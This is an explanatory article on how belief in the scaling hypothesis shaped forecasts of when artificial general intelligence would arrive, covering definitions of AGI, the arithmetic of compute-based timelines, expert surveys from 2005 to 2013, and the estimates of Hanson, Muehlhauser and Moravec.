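# The belief that scale is enough for general intelligence, and how it changed forecasts of when AGI would arrive

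## The scaling hypothesis and how uncertainty about a date is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks that people can. Around 2010, informed guesses about when it would arrive ranged from one decade to thousands of years. Over the next decade, a small group of researchers, and later a large one, came to believe the scaling hypothesis, which holds that neural networks will become generally intelligent if trained with enough computing power and data. The hypothesis offers a way to estimate when AGI will arrive, because people can measure how fast computing power grows.

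### Definitions of AGI

Forecasters often mean different things by AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, means a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this definition leaves out physical tasks such as walking. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this standard into ten equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

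Surveys tend to define the milestone by the work machines can do. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. For a very similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap of about 70 years, though they suspect the wording. Definitions varied even more in older surveys. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes one about when a machine would pass the Turing test, by being taken for a person in conversation, and another about when machines could carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.

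In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan sensibly around the cloud from below, even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it. The concept of AGI likewise becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and Ord thinks it is already debatable whether current systems qualify.

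### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running the network on an example, measuring the error in its output, shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. For a language model, each example is a piece of text, and the task is to predict what comes next.

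Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each parameter takes part in a few operations for each piece of data, so training compute rises roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest training run in a summary of findings by Epoch AI, a research group, is that of xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a little over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3.

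### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, distinguished two versions of the idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong version holds that once researchers have an architecture (an arrangement of a network's parts) that they can enlarge and apply to almost anything, they need only train larger and larger networks using known, simple methods. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour then appears without anyone designing it, because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data.

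In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, computing power is necessary but important algorithms are still missing. Researchers would have to find them piece by piece, roughly as if they were copying a mammal's brain one module at a time. More compute speeds up this search but does not replace it. The two camps would therefore disagree about whether a laboratory with unlimited compute but no new ideas could reach general intelligence.

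Branwen also listed ways the strong version could fail. Training might need more text than exists, the networks might have to be absurdly large, or current networks might level off at poor performance because abstraction requires a different architecture. A forecaster can in principle calculate the extra wait for an absurdly large network, but can infer very little about the date from the growth of computing power if the architecture is wrong.

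Better algorithms alone do not count against the strong version, because many of them just let a laboratory reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters include this algorithmic progress in what they call effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth from better hardware, larger spending and more efficient algorithms and gets about tenfold a year. It calls this estimate conservative but warns that the uncertainties of the three factors compound. The calculation covers methods that make an existing approach need less compute, but not the discoveries that the weak version is about, without which no amount of compute would be enough.

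### A timeline is a distribution

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives, rather than a single year. Forecasters in this field call that distribution a timeline. The 10% year is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will have arrived. The 50% year is the median, and the span from the 10% year to the 90% year is the 80% interval.

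Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is a leading proponent of short timelines. Ord's Forethought essay gives Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year, but puts only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Most such distributions are skewed toward later dates, because AGI cannot arrive before today but might take a very long time. Ord's own distribution is for AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific progress, and has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

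Survey researchers have to build these curves from a few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to the three points, and then averaged everyone's curves. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median for HLMI was 34 years away. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, and their median was 17 years away. So the form of the question alone can double the median wait, and a shift of a few years between differently worded surveys may come only from the wording.

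### Two kinds of width

"Uncertainty about AGI" can refer to how unsure each person is or to how much people disagree with one another. Economists met the same ambiguity in forecasts of inflation and growth. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) used "consensus" for the agreement between different people's single-number predictions and "uncertainty" for the spread of each forecaster's probability distribution. They found that the disagreement between forecasters tends to understate how unsure they are individually.

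When someone averages several people's distributions, the two widths add up exactly:

variance of the averaged forecast = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of the individual means

Take two invented forecasters, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The average variance is 25 and the variance of the means is 100, so the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of √125, about 11 years. Two people who both centre on 2040, each with a standard deviation of 11 years, produce an average just as wide although they agree completely. The averaged curve alone does not reveal which situation lies behind it. (Real timelines have such long tails, sometimes including "never", that percentiles usually describe them better than variances do.)

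Disagreement among forecasters is easy to confuse with the uncertainty of a single forecaster. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on threats to humanity's survival asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 59 published answers have a median of 2033, and the middle half fall between 2031 and 2036. That range shows how much the respondents' medians differ, so its narrowness doesn't mean that each respondent was nearly certain of the date. One commenter compared it with Kokotajlo's own forecast for superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, whose 10% and 90% years were 2027 and 2195. Another replied, correctly, that one person's beliefs and many people's medians are different kinds of distribution. The respondents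 also agreed partly because of who attended, since people who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to work on its dangers.

The charts by Grace and colleagues show yet another width, the band around their average curve. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, but they warned that this was because the sample was larger, not because the predictions had converged.

None of these widths measures accuracy. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for AI and found that the experts contradicted each other considerably, so many had to be wrong however sure they felt.

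### Earlier and narrower

A forecast can become earlier, meaning that its median moves to a sooner year, or narrower, meaning that its 10% and 90% years move closer together. It can also do both at once. Suppose a forecaster's 10% and 90% years are 10 and 100 years away, and she then halves every waiting time. The interval shrinks from 90 years to 45, but the late date is still ten times as far away as the early one. She now expects AGI sooner, but it is doubtful that she knows more about what AGI requires.

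Inflation forecasts show a related effect. In *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, Vansteenberghe (2024) found that the distance between the consensus forecast and the central bank's 2% target accounted for about 70% of the variation in forecasters' average uncertainty about euro-area inflation. Vansteenberghe corrects for this by dividing each forecaster's spread by the spread expected at that distance. A rough equivalent for AGI is to compare the wait until a 90% chance of arrival with the wait until a 10% chance as a ratio, as well as by the number of years between them.

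Forecasts sometimes narrow without moving much. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported dates only slightly earlier than before but was somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo was more confident because three ways of predicting when AI could replace a company's programmers had given nearly the same answer. A co-author thought the model was overconfident and lowered the chance of reaching that point by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the late end of the curve leaves out political delay.

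### Why belief in scaling can narrow a forecast

If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, a forecaster must guess how many are missing and how often such ideas turn up. In an invented example, one to ten discoveries are missing and one arrives every 15 years, so the wait is 15 to 150 years. But discoveries arrive irregularly. If they come at random at that average rate, a single discovery has a 10% chance of arriving within 19 months and a 10% chance of taking more than 34 years, and ten have a 10% chance of taking more than 210 years. The wait has no upper limit, because someone can always add another missing idea to the list.

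If only compute is missing, the sum is simpler:

years to wait = missing orders of magnitude ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI needs between three and nine orders of magnitude more compute than the largest training run so far. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the wait is 6 to 18 years. If it only doubles every two years, which is 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is 20 to 60 years.

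The forecaster in this example is still very uncertain, since three to nine orders of magnitude means anything from a thousand to a billion times more compute. But the scaling hypothesis lets the forecaster turn that range into dates, because with exponential growth each order of magnitude takes the same number of years. The millionfold range spans 12 years if growth is fast and 40 if it is slow. In both cases, the late date is three times as far off as the early one.

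Partial belief behaves less neatly. Suppose a forecaster splits her probability between the 6-to-18-year wait and the 15-to-150-year wait, treating every year within each range as equally likely. These are the resulting waits in years:

| Probability that scale is enough | 10% | 50% | 90% | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 83 | 137 | 108 |
| 50% | 8 | 18 | 123 | 115 |
| 80% | 8 | 14 | 83 | 75 |
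| 100% | 7 | 12 | 17 | 10 |

When the forecaster goes from rejecting the scaling hypothesis to giving it even odds, her median date moves 65 years earlier and her interval becomes slightly wider. The late end of the interval moves close to the present only when she is nearly sure the hypothesis is true. By this arithmetic, a community half persuaded by scaling should produce forecasts that are much earlier but no narrower.

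The calculation also needs an estimate of how much more compute AGI would require, which existing data doesn't directly provide. The best-known attempt, the biological anchors model of 2020, based its estimate mainly on the human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is an undemonstrated assumption.

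Growth in compute is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that pace, the invented gap of three to nine orders of magnitude would close in about 4 to 13 years. But the computing power a dollar buys has grown by only 49% a year since 2023. On a fixed budget, and without better algorithms, closing the same gap would take about 18 to 53 years. Most of the difference comes from increased spending. The cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, which no company or country can keep up indefinitely.

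A slowdown in compute growth would delay the latest dates in a forecast most. If compute grew tenfold every two years for a decade and then only doubled every two years, a compute gap of three orders of magnitude would still close in 6 years, but a gap of nine would take 37 years instead of 18. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled a version of this slowdown using OpenAI's projection of its own compute. They estimated that AI would reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a month 7 years later than the past trend implies. Their model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone.

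## Expert forecasts from 2005 to 2013: from decades to centuries

In a 2009 video conversation, *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, the two speakers' forecasts for superintelligent AI differed by a factor of about a hundred. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), expected people to build an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence within one to ten decades, probably toward the lower end. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at MIT, agreed that the laws of physics allow such a machine, but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate.

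Aaronson based his forecast on how little progress the field had made. In the 1960s, researchers had considered computer vision a summer project for an undergraduate. Fifty years later, they understood that they were competing with a billion years of evolution. He was unsure of his estimate and said "my uncertainty is in the exponent", meaning that the wait could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Yudkowsky suggested that Aaronson was converting a feeling of great difficulty into a similarly large number of years, and Aaronson said this was basically correct.

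Yudkowsky also pointed out that a forecaster who spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude should expect a problem to remain unsolved for about as long as it already has, which for AI meant another 50 or 60 years. He acknowledged that this rule is flawed, because a forecaster who follows it will still be predicting a long wait two days before AI arrives.

Aaronson had given fuller reasons in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). Theoretical computer scientists often face problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve, so they learn to look for an easier question that someone must answer first. Nobody working on those easier questions can see how far away the original goal is. If forced to guess, he would say "many more centuries or millennia". Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge. He argued that anyone who doesn't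 know how to build AI will find it hard and feel that it must be far off, whether it is five years away or five hundred.

Both men thought the obstacle was a lack of understanding. Yudkowsky considered AI mainly a question of software, so he did not think Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, helped predict the date. His forecast was early, but not because he believed in scale.

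### Seven surveys

Others put the question to larger groups. In 2005 William Bainbridge polled 26 contributors to a series of reports on converging technologies. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* reports the results. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, had the audience vote on multiple-choice questions. They never published the answers, but Müller and Bostrom obtained some and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The entrepreneur Bruce Klein collected 888 answers online in 2007.

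For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers who work directly on general intelligence. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a conference at the Future of Humanity Institute, their research centre at Oxford. Alexander Kruel began interviewing researchers by email in 2011, and 20 people gave him full numerical answers, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

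Müller and Bostrom ran the largest survey that asked for probabilities. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 answers. One group, TOP100, consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied.

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | The power and knowledge exist to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | – | 2085 | – |
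| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 or never (81% of answers) | – |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | – | 2030–2050 | – |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | AI passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 | AI can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
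| Kruel, from 2011 | 20 | AI is roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, everyone | 170 | AI can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100 only | 29 | Same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

All the years are medians, except in the AI@50 row. The first three surveys asked only when the milestone would arrive, so their dates are not strictly the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of it. Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is easier to reach than the HLMI of the later surveys by Grace and colleagues, which covers every task.

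In the surveys that collected probabilities, every median 50% year falls between 2035 and 2050. Goertzel and colleagues saw similar agreement among their own survey, Klein's and AI@50, and concluded that significant numbers of informed people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century or sooner. AI@50 is weak evidence for this, because only 23 of its 123 voters chose a date within 50 years, while 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never".

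Some of that pessimism may come from the wording of the question. In MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser suspected that some voters took "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness, which many people think a machine cannot have. He added that many of the voters were students. In another vote on the same day, about half of those who answered thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, which is consistent with his suspicion.

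### The disagreement behind the medians

A median is the middle answer, so it stays the same however far away the most extreme answers lie. The means and standard deviations for the TOP100 group look very different:

| Chance that HLMI exists | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

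The means are later than the medians because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012. For all 170 respondents, the 50% year has a median of 2040, a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years. Müller and Bostrom left out of these figures the answer "never", which seven people chose for the 50% year and 28, about one in six, chose for the 90% year.

A standard deviation of 110 years is possible even if most of the group gave similar dates. If 28 people had answered 2050 and one had answered 2650, the mean would be 2071 and the standard deviation about 110 years, almost exactly the published figures. So the standard deviation shows that at least a few eminent researchers expected a wait of centuries, but it reveals little about the rest.

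In a 2011 survey, Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents by what year human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the full range from 2030 to 3050. For a 90% chance, the middle half ran from 2100 to 2250, and the latest answer was the year 10,000. These figures leave out five of the 35 respondents. Two of the five implied that human-level AI was impossible, and the other three put the chance that it would ever arrive between 50% and 90%.

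Individuals were also unsure. Someone who gave all three median answers from 2011 would have put the 10% year 17 years away and the 90% year 139 years away, about eight times as far. For the TOP100 medians, the ratio is about five.

Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and about 18% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only seven later said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%.

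### Who answered

Most of these samples came from meetings that attract people who take AGI seriously. Sandberg and Bostrom described theirs as an "already self-selected group" and advised treating the results with great caution. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than those who don't, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take.

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date among public predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Kruel's interviews show a wider gap, with medians of 2031 and 2062. Each of these groups had only 10 to 16 people, so the sizes of the gaps are rough, but AGI researchers gave the earlier median in both sources. Müller and Bostrom's AGI conference group also gave an earlier median than their TOP100 group, 2040 against 2050. The conference group supplied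 72 of the 170 answers, which helps explain why the combined median is also 2040.

The earlier dates are not necessarily less accurate. As AI Impacts observed, AGI researchers have the most reason to be optimistic but probably also the most relevant knowledge, and a survey cannot separate the effects of optimism and knowledge on their forecasts.

Non-response is another problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They worried that other sceptics had stayed silent for the same reason, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them to answer, and three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the third, from the other group, expected it later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their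 worry in these answers, but three are too few to settle the question. About 15 of the 29 TOP100 respondents put the 50% year at 2050 or earlier. Since 71 people in that group never replied, the share of all 100 who held that view could be anything from about 15% to 86%.

### Ideas before money

The surveys also recorded what respondents thought AGI would require, and few answers resembled the scaling hypothesis. Goertzel and colleagues asked the AGI-09 participants how $100 billion a year in funding would change their dates. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the funding moved the dates by only a few years, though some participants read $1 billion because of a typing error. Many said that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several thought that so much money would slow the work by drawing researchers into fundraising and administration. A believer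 in the strong scaling hypothesis should have answered very differently, since $100 billion buys an enormous amount of computing.

Müller and Bostrom also asked about research approaches, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. More than a third of respondents therefore chose each ingredient of the scaling hypothesis, but 33% chose methods that were "currently completely unknown". Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so in 2013 people who thought neural networks or faster hardware important did not noticeably expect HLMI any sooner.

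### Hanson's measure of distance covered

The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, thought it better to ask experts about the past. In Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post that he kept adding to for five years, he asked people with about 20 years in a subfield how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance from where it began to human-level ability. If progress continues at the same rate,

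years remaining = 20 ÷ share covered − 20

Hanson himself guessed that the previous 20 years had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level AI, at least in the probability-related work he knew best, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. At a constant pace, the remaining distance would take 180 years if the share was 10% and 380 years if it was 5%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

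Later answers varied by subfield. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Wendy Hall under 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, the task of finding values that meet a set of conditions, had passed human ability 20 years earlier. In 2013, seven years before GPT-3, Claire Cardie estimated 20% for natural language processing, which implies human-level performance around 2093.

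The method has advantages, because experts know the history of their own subfield far better than they know the future of AI, and a question about the past leaves less room for optimism about their own projects. But Hanson's sample was only about 15 people he happened to meet at events. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated that their answers implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020. A similar question in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers implied 36 years, or 142 for the eight respondents with at least 20 years in their field.

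A deeper difficulty is that Hanson's estimate depends on how progress is measured. Suppose some ability depends on a quantity that has to grow about a millionfold and doubles every two years, so the growth takes 40 years. After 20 years the quantity has grown about a thousandfold and is only a thousandth of what is needed, so Hanson's formula gives a remaining wait of about 20,000 years instead of 20. Measured in doublings, progress is already half complete. Hanson's respondents judged ability rather than computing power, and nobody knows which measure suits ability. But a believer in scaling measures progress in orders of magnitude of compute, and could accept all the respondents' percentages while rejecting the forecast of centuries.

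Hanson also asked whether progress was speeding up. The answers he collected in 2012 mentioned no noticeable acceleration. In 2014, Aaron Dollar reported some acceleration in robotic grasping. In 2015, David Kelley saw it in big data analysis, but only over the previous two or three years. In 2016, Henry Kautz and Jeff Legault saw it in the previous five years of work on language and on robotics. Two others reported a slowdown in 2014 and 2015. The evidence is weak because so few people answered, but it suggests that some researchers had begun to notice a change by the middle of the decade.

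### Why experts might forecast AGI badly

In their 2012 study of 95 predicted dates, Armstrong and Sotala gave theoretical reasons to distrust all such estimates. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, and until then no forecaster can find out that their prediction was correct. Forecasters could still have broken the problem into parts, but surprisingly few did.

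Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that gets done if enough people spend enough time and money on it, like making a film or a video game, and outsiders can estimate fairly well how long it will take. Insight means finding an idea that nobody has had. They complained that many forecasters predicted when computers would match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second, and then assumed that AGI would follow, which accounted for the grind but not the insight. In these terms, the strong scaling hypothesis is the claim that only grind remains. Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on grind alone only from someone who had first made a good case for that claim.

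They thought forecasts of whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer) came closest to meeting this standard. But when Anders Sandberg simulated possible dates for it, the results covered the whole century. In a talk about the study, Armstrong said his own 80% interval for AGI was something like 5 to 100 years.

About a third of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, soon enough to make the work seem important but late enough that nobody could hold a wrong prediction against the forecaster for most of a career. Predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

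Their best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The label "expert authority" described how someone had reached a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala had taken it to mean that the person was an expert. As a result, people such as Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Both authors agreed with the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

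| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, though each contains few predictions. The error doesn't affect the finding that experts contradicted one another or the argument about feedback.

### Muehlhauser's case for wide uncertainty

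Muehlhauser's MIRI essay combined much of this evidence into a single argument. It started with expert judgement, which he considered weak for the reasons Armstrong and Sotala gave. He thought the most representative survey was Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, whose most common answer was that human-level AI was more than 50 years away. That answer did well, but it could mean a few more decades or thousands of years, so even this survey gave no evidence that experts could pick the right decade.

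Muehlhauser next considered hardware. Computing power per dollar had grown steadily for decades, and in 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had based a forecast of AI on such trends. Ten years later Vinge conceded that people might have enough hardware for AI and still lack the software. Like Armstrong and Sotala, Muehlhauser made a partial exception for whole brain emulation, where the brain supplies the software.

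That left software, and Muehlhauser knew of no general measure of its progress. Progress had been spectacular in some areas and very slow in others. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve one standard planning problem fell by a factor of about 43 million, with faster processors accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He compared AI to mathematics, where people cannot predict even the order of discoveries. In the 1920s David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a certain number involving √2 is transcendental. The transcendence proof came within a few years, the proof of Fermat's last theorem came in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Muehlhauser wrote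 in 2013.

Computer chess was the exception. In 1989 David Levy asked 43 participants in the world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human world champion. It happened in 1997, which one person guessed. Thirteen guessed earlier years, 28 guessed later ones, up to 2056, and one said never. Kurzweil, who extended the trend in playing strength, was almost exactly right. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1976 that a grandmaster-level program would bring machines very close to superhuman intelligence, but it did not, so the predictable trend in chess was a poor guide to when general intelligence would arrive.

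Finally, Muehlhauser listed events that could break any trend. Moore's law might end, or discoveries might get harder as researchers used up the easy ones. Society might collapse, or people might decide they did not want machines more powerful than themselves. Other events would bring AI sooner, such as a breakthrough in understanding how the brain computes, or a national race like the one that followed Sputnik. He could not tell which of these would happen, or in what order.

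Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be as much as 70% confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. He said that this constrained his own forecast quite a lot, and it rules out the long waits that Hanson and Aaronson expected. But it hardly limits the median, because someone could give a 65% chance to AI within 30 years, or to a wait of more than a century, and still meet both conditions. Most of the survey medians also meet them. The TOP100 medians, for example, imply a chance of somewhat under 50% by 2043. Muehlhauser admitted that he had not explained his reasoning in detail, and he returned to the subject with a longer review in 2015.

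Muehlhauser did describe what would justify a narrower forecast. Someone would have to find a measure that grows predictably enough to extrapolate, and then show that a given level of it reliably means AGI has arrived. Chess ratings grew predictably enough, but no rating reliably indicated AGI. Computing power also grew predictably enough, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had already used it to forecast a date. But in 2013 Muehlhauser knew of no good argument that any measure met the second condition.

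## Forecasting a date from computing power, 1998 to 2011

Well before 2013, a few forecasters had proposed computing power as the measure Muehlhauser wanted, with AGI arriving when computers matched the computing power of the human brain. They mostly predicted dates in the 2020s, while the median answers in surveys from the period fell between 2035 and 2050.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

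The best-known calculation of this kind came from a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood the retina fairly well, and they had written computer vision programs that did a similar job. The calculation has four steps:

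1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it refreshes them about ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Doing the retina's job therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
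3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS.
4. At the rate prices were falling, a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in the 2020s.

The last step is sensitive to the growth rate. In 1990, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS, so reaching 100 million MIPS at the same price takes about 27 doublings. According to Moravec, computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS in 2017 if power doubled every year, in 2030 if it doubled every 18 months and in 2043 if it doubled every two years.

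Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and an estimate ten times larger would have fit the result equally well if Kasparov had applied one three-hundredth.

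Moravec's forecast depends as much on the $1,000 price as on the biology. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available.

His own earlier forecasts, which Moravec (2004) recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, show how much the budget matters:

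| Date of estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | When it could exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | Same | A supercomputer, with as much effort as weapons laboratories put in | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

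The date moved by about 40 years. In 1974 Moravec had found that the price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in his estimate of the brain's power accounts for 10 years of the delay, and cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 accounts for a little over 30 years.

### Whether hardware sets the pace

Moravec also argued that AI improves at the same rate as the computers available to researchers. Vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Faster computers also changed how people wrote programs. The first good text-reading programs relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec expected learning to become more important as computers became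 more powerful, which anticipates part of the scaling hypothesis.

He also argued against expecting AI's slow progress to continue. He said that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, even though general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, because research groups bought cheaper machines and more of them. If so, 30 years of disappointing results are weak evidence of how hard AI is, since most of the programs had barely the computing power of an insect. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

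Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that the pattern was general. Moravec had drawn his examples from fields such as chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had long avoided because they expected computing power to limit progress there. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on such problems to follow hardware. Moravec replied that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by studying only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge.

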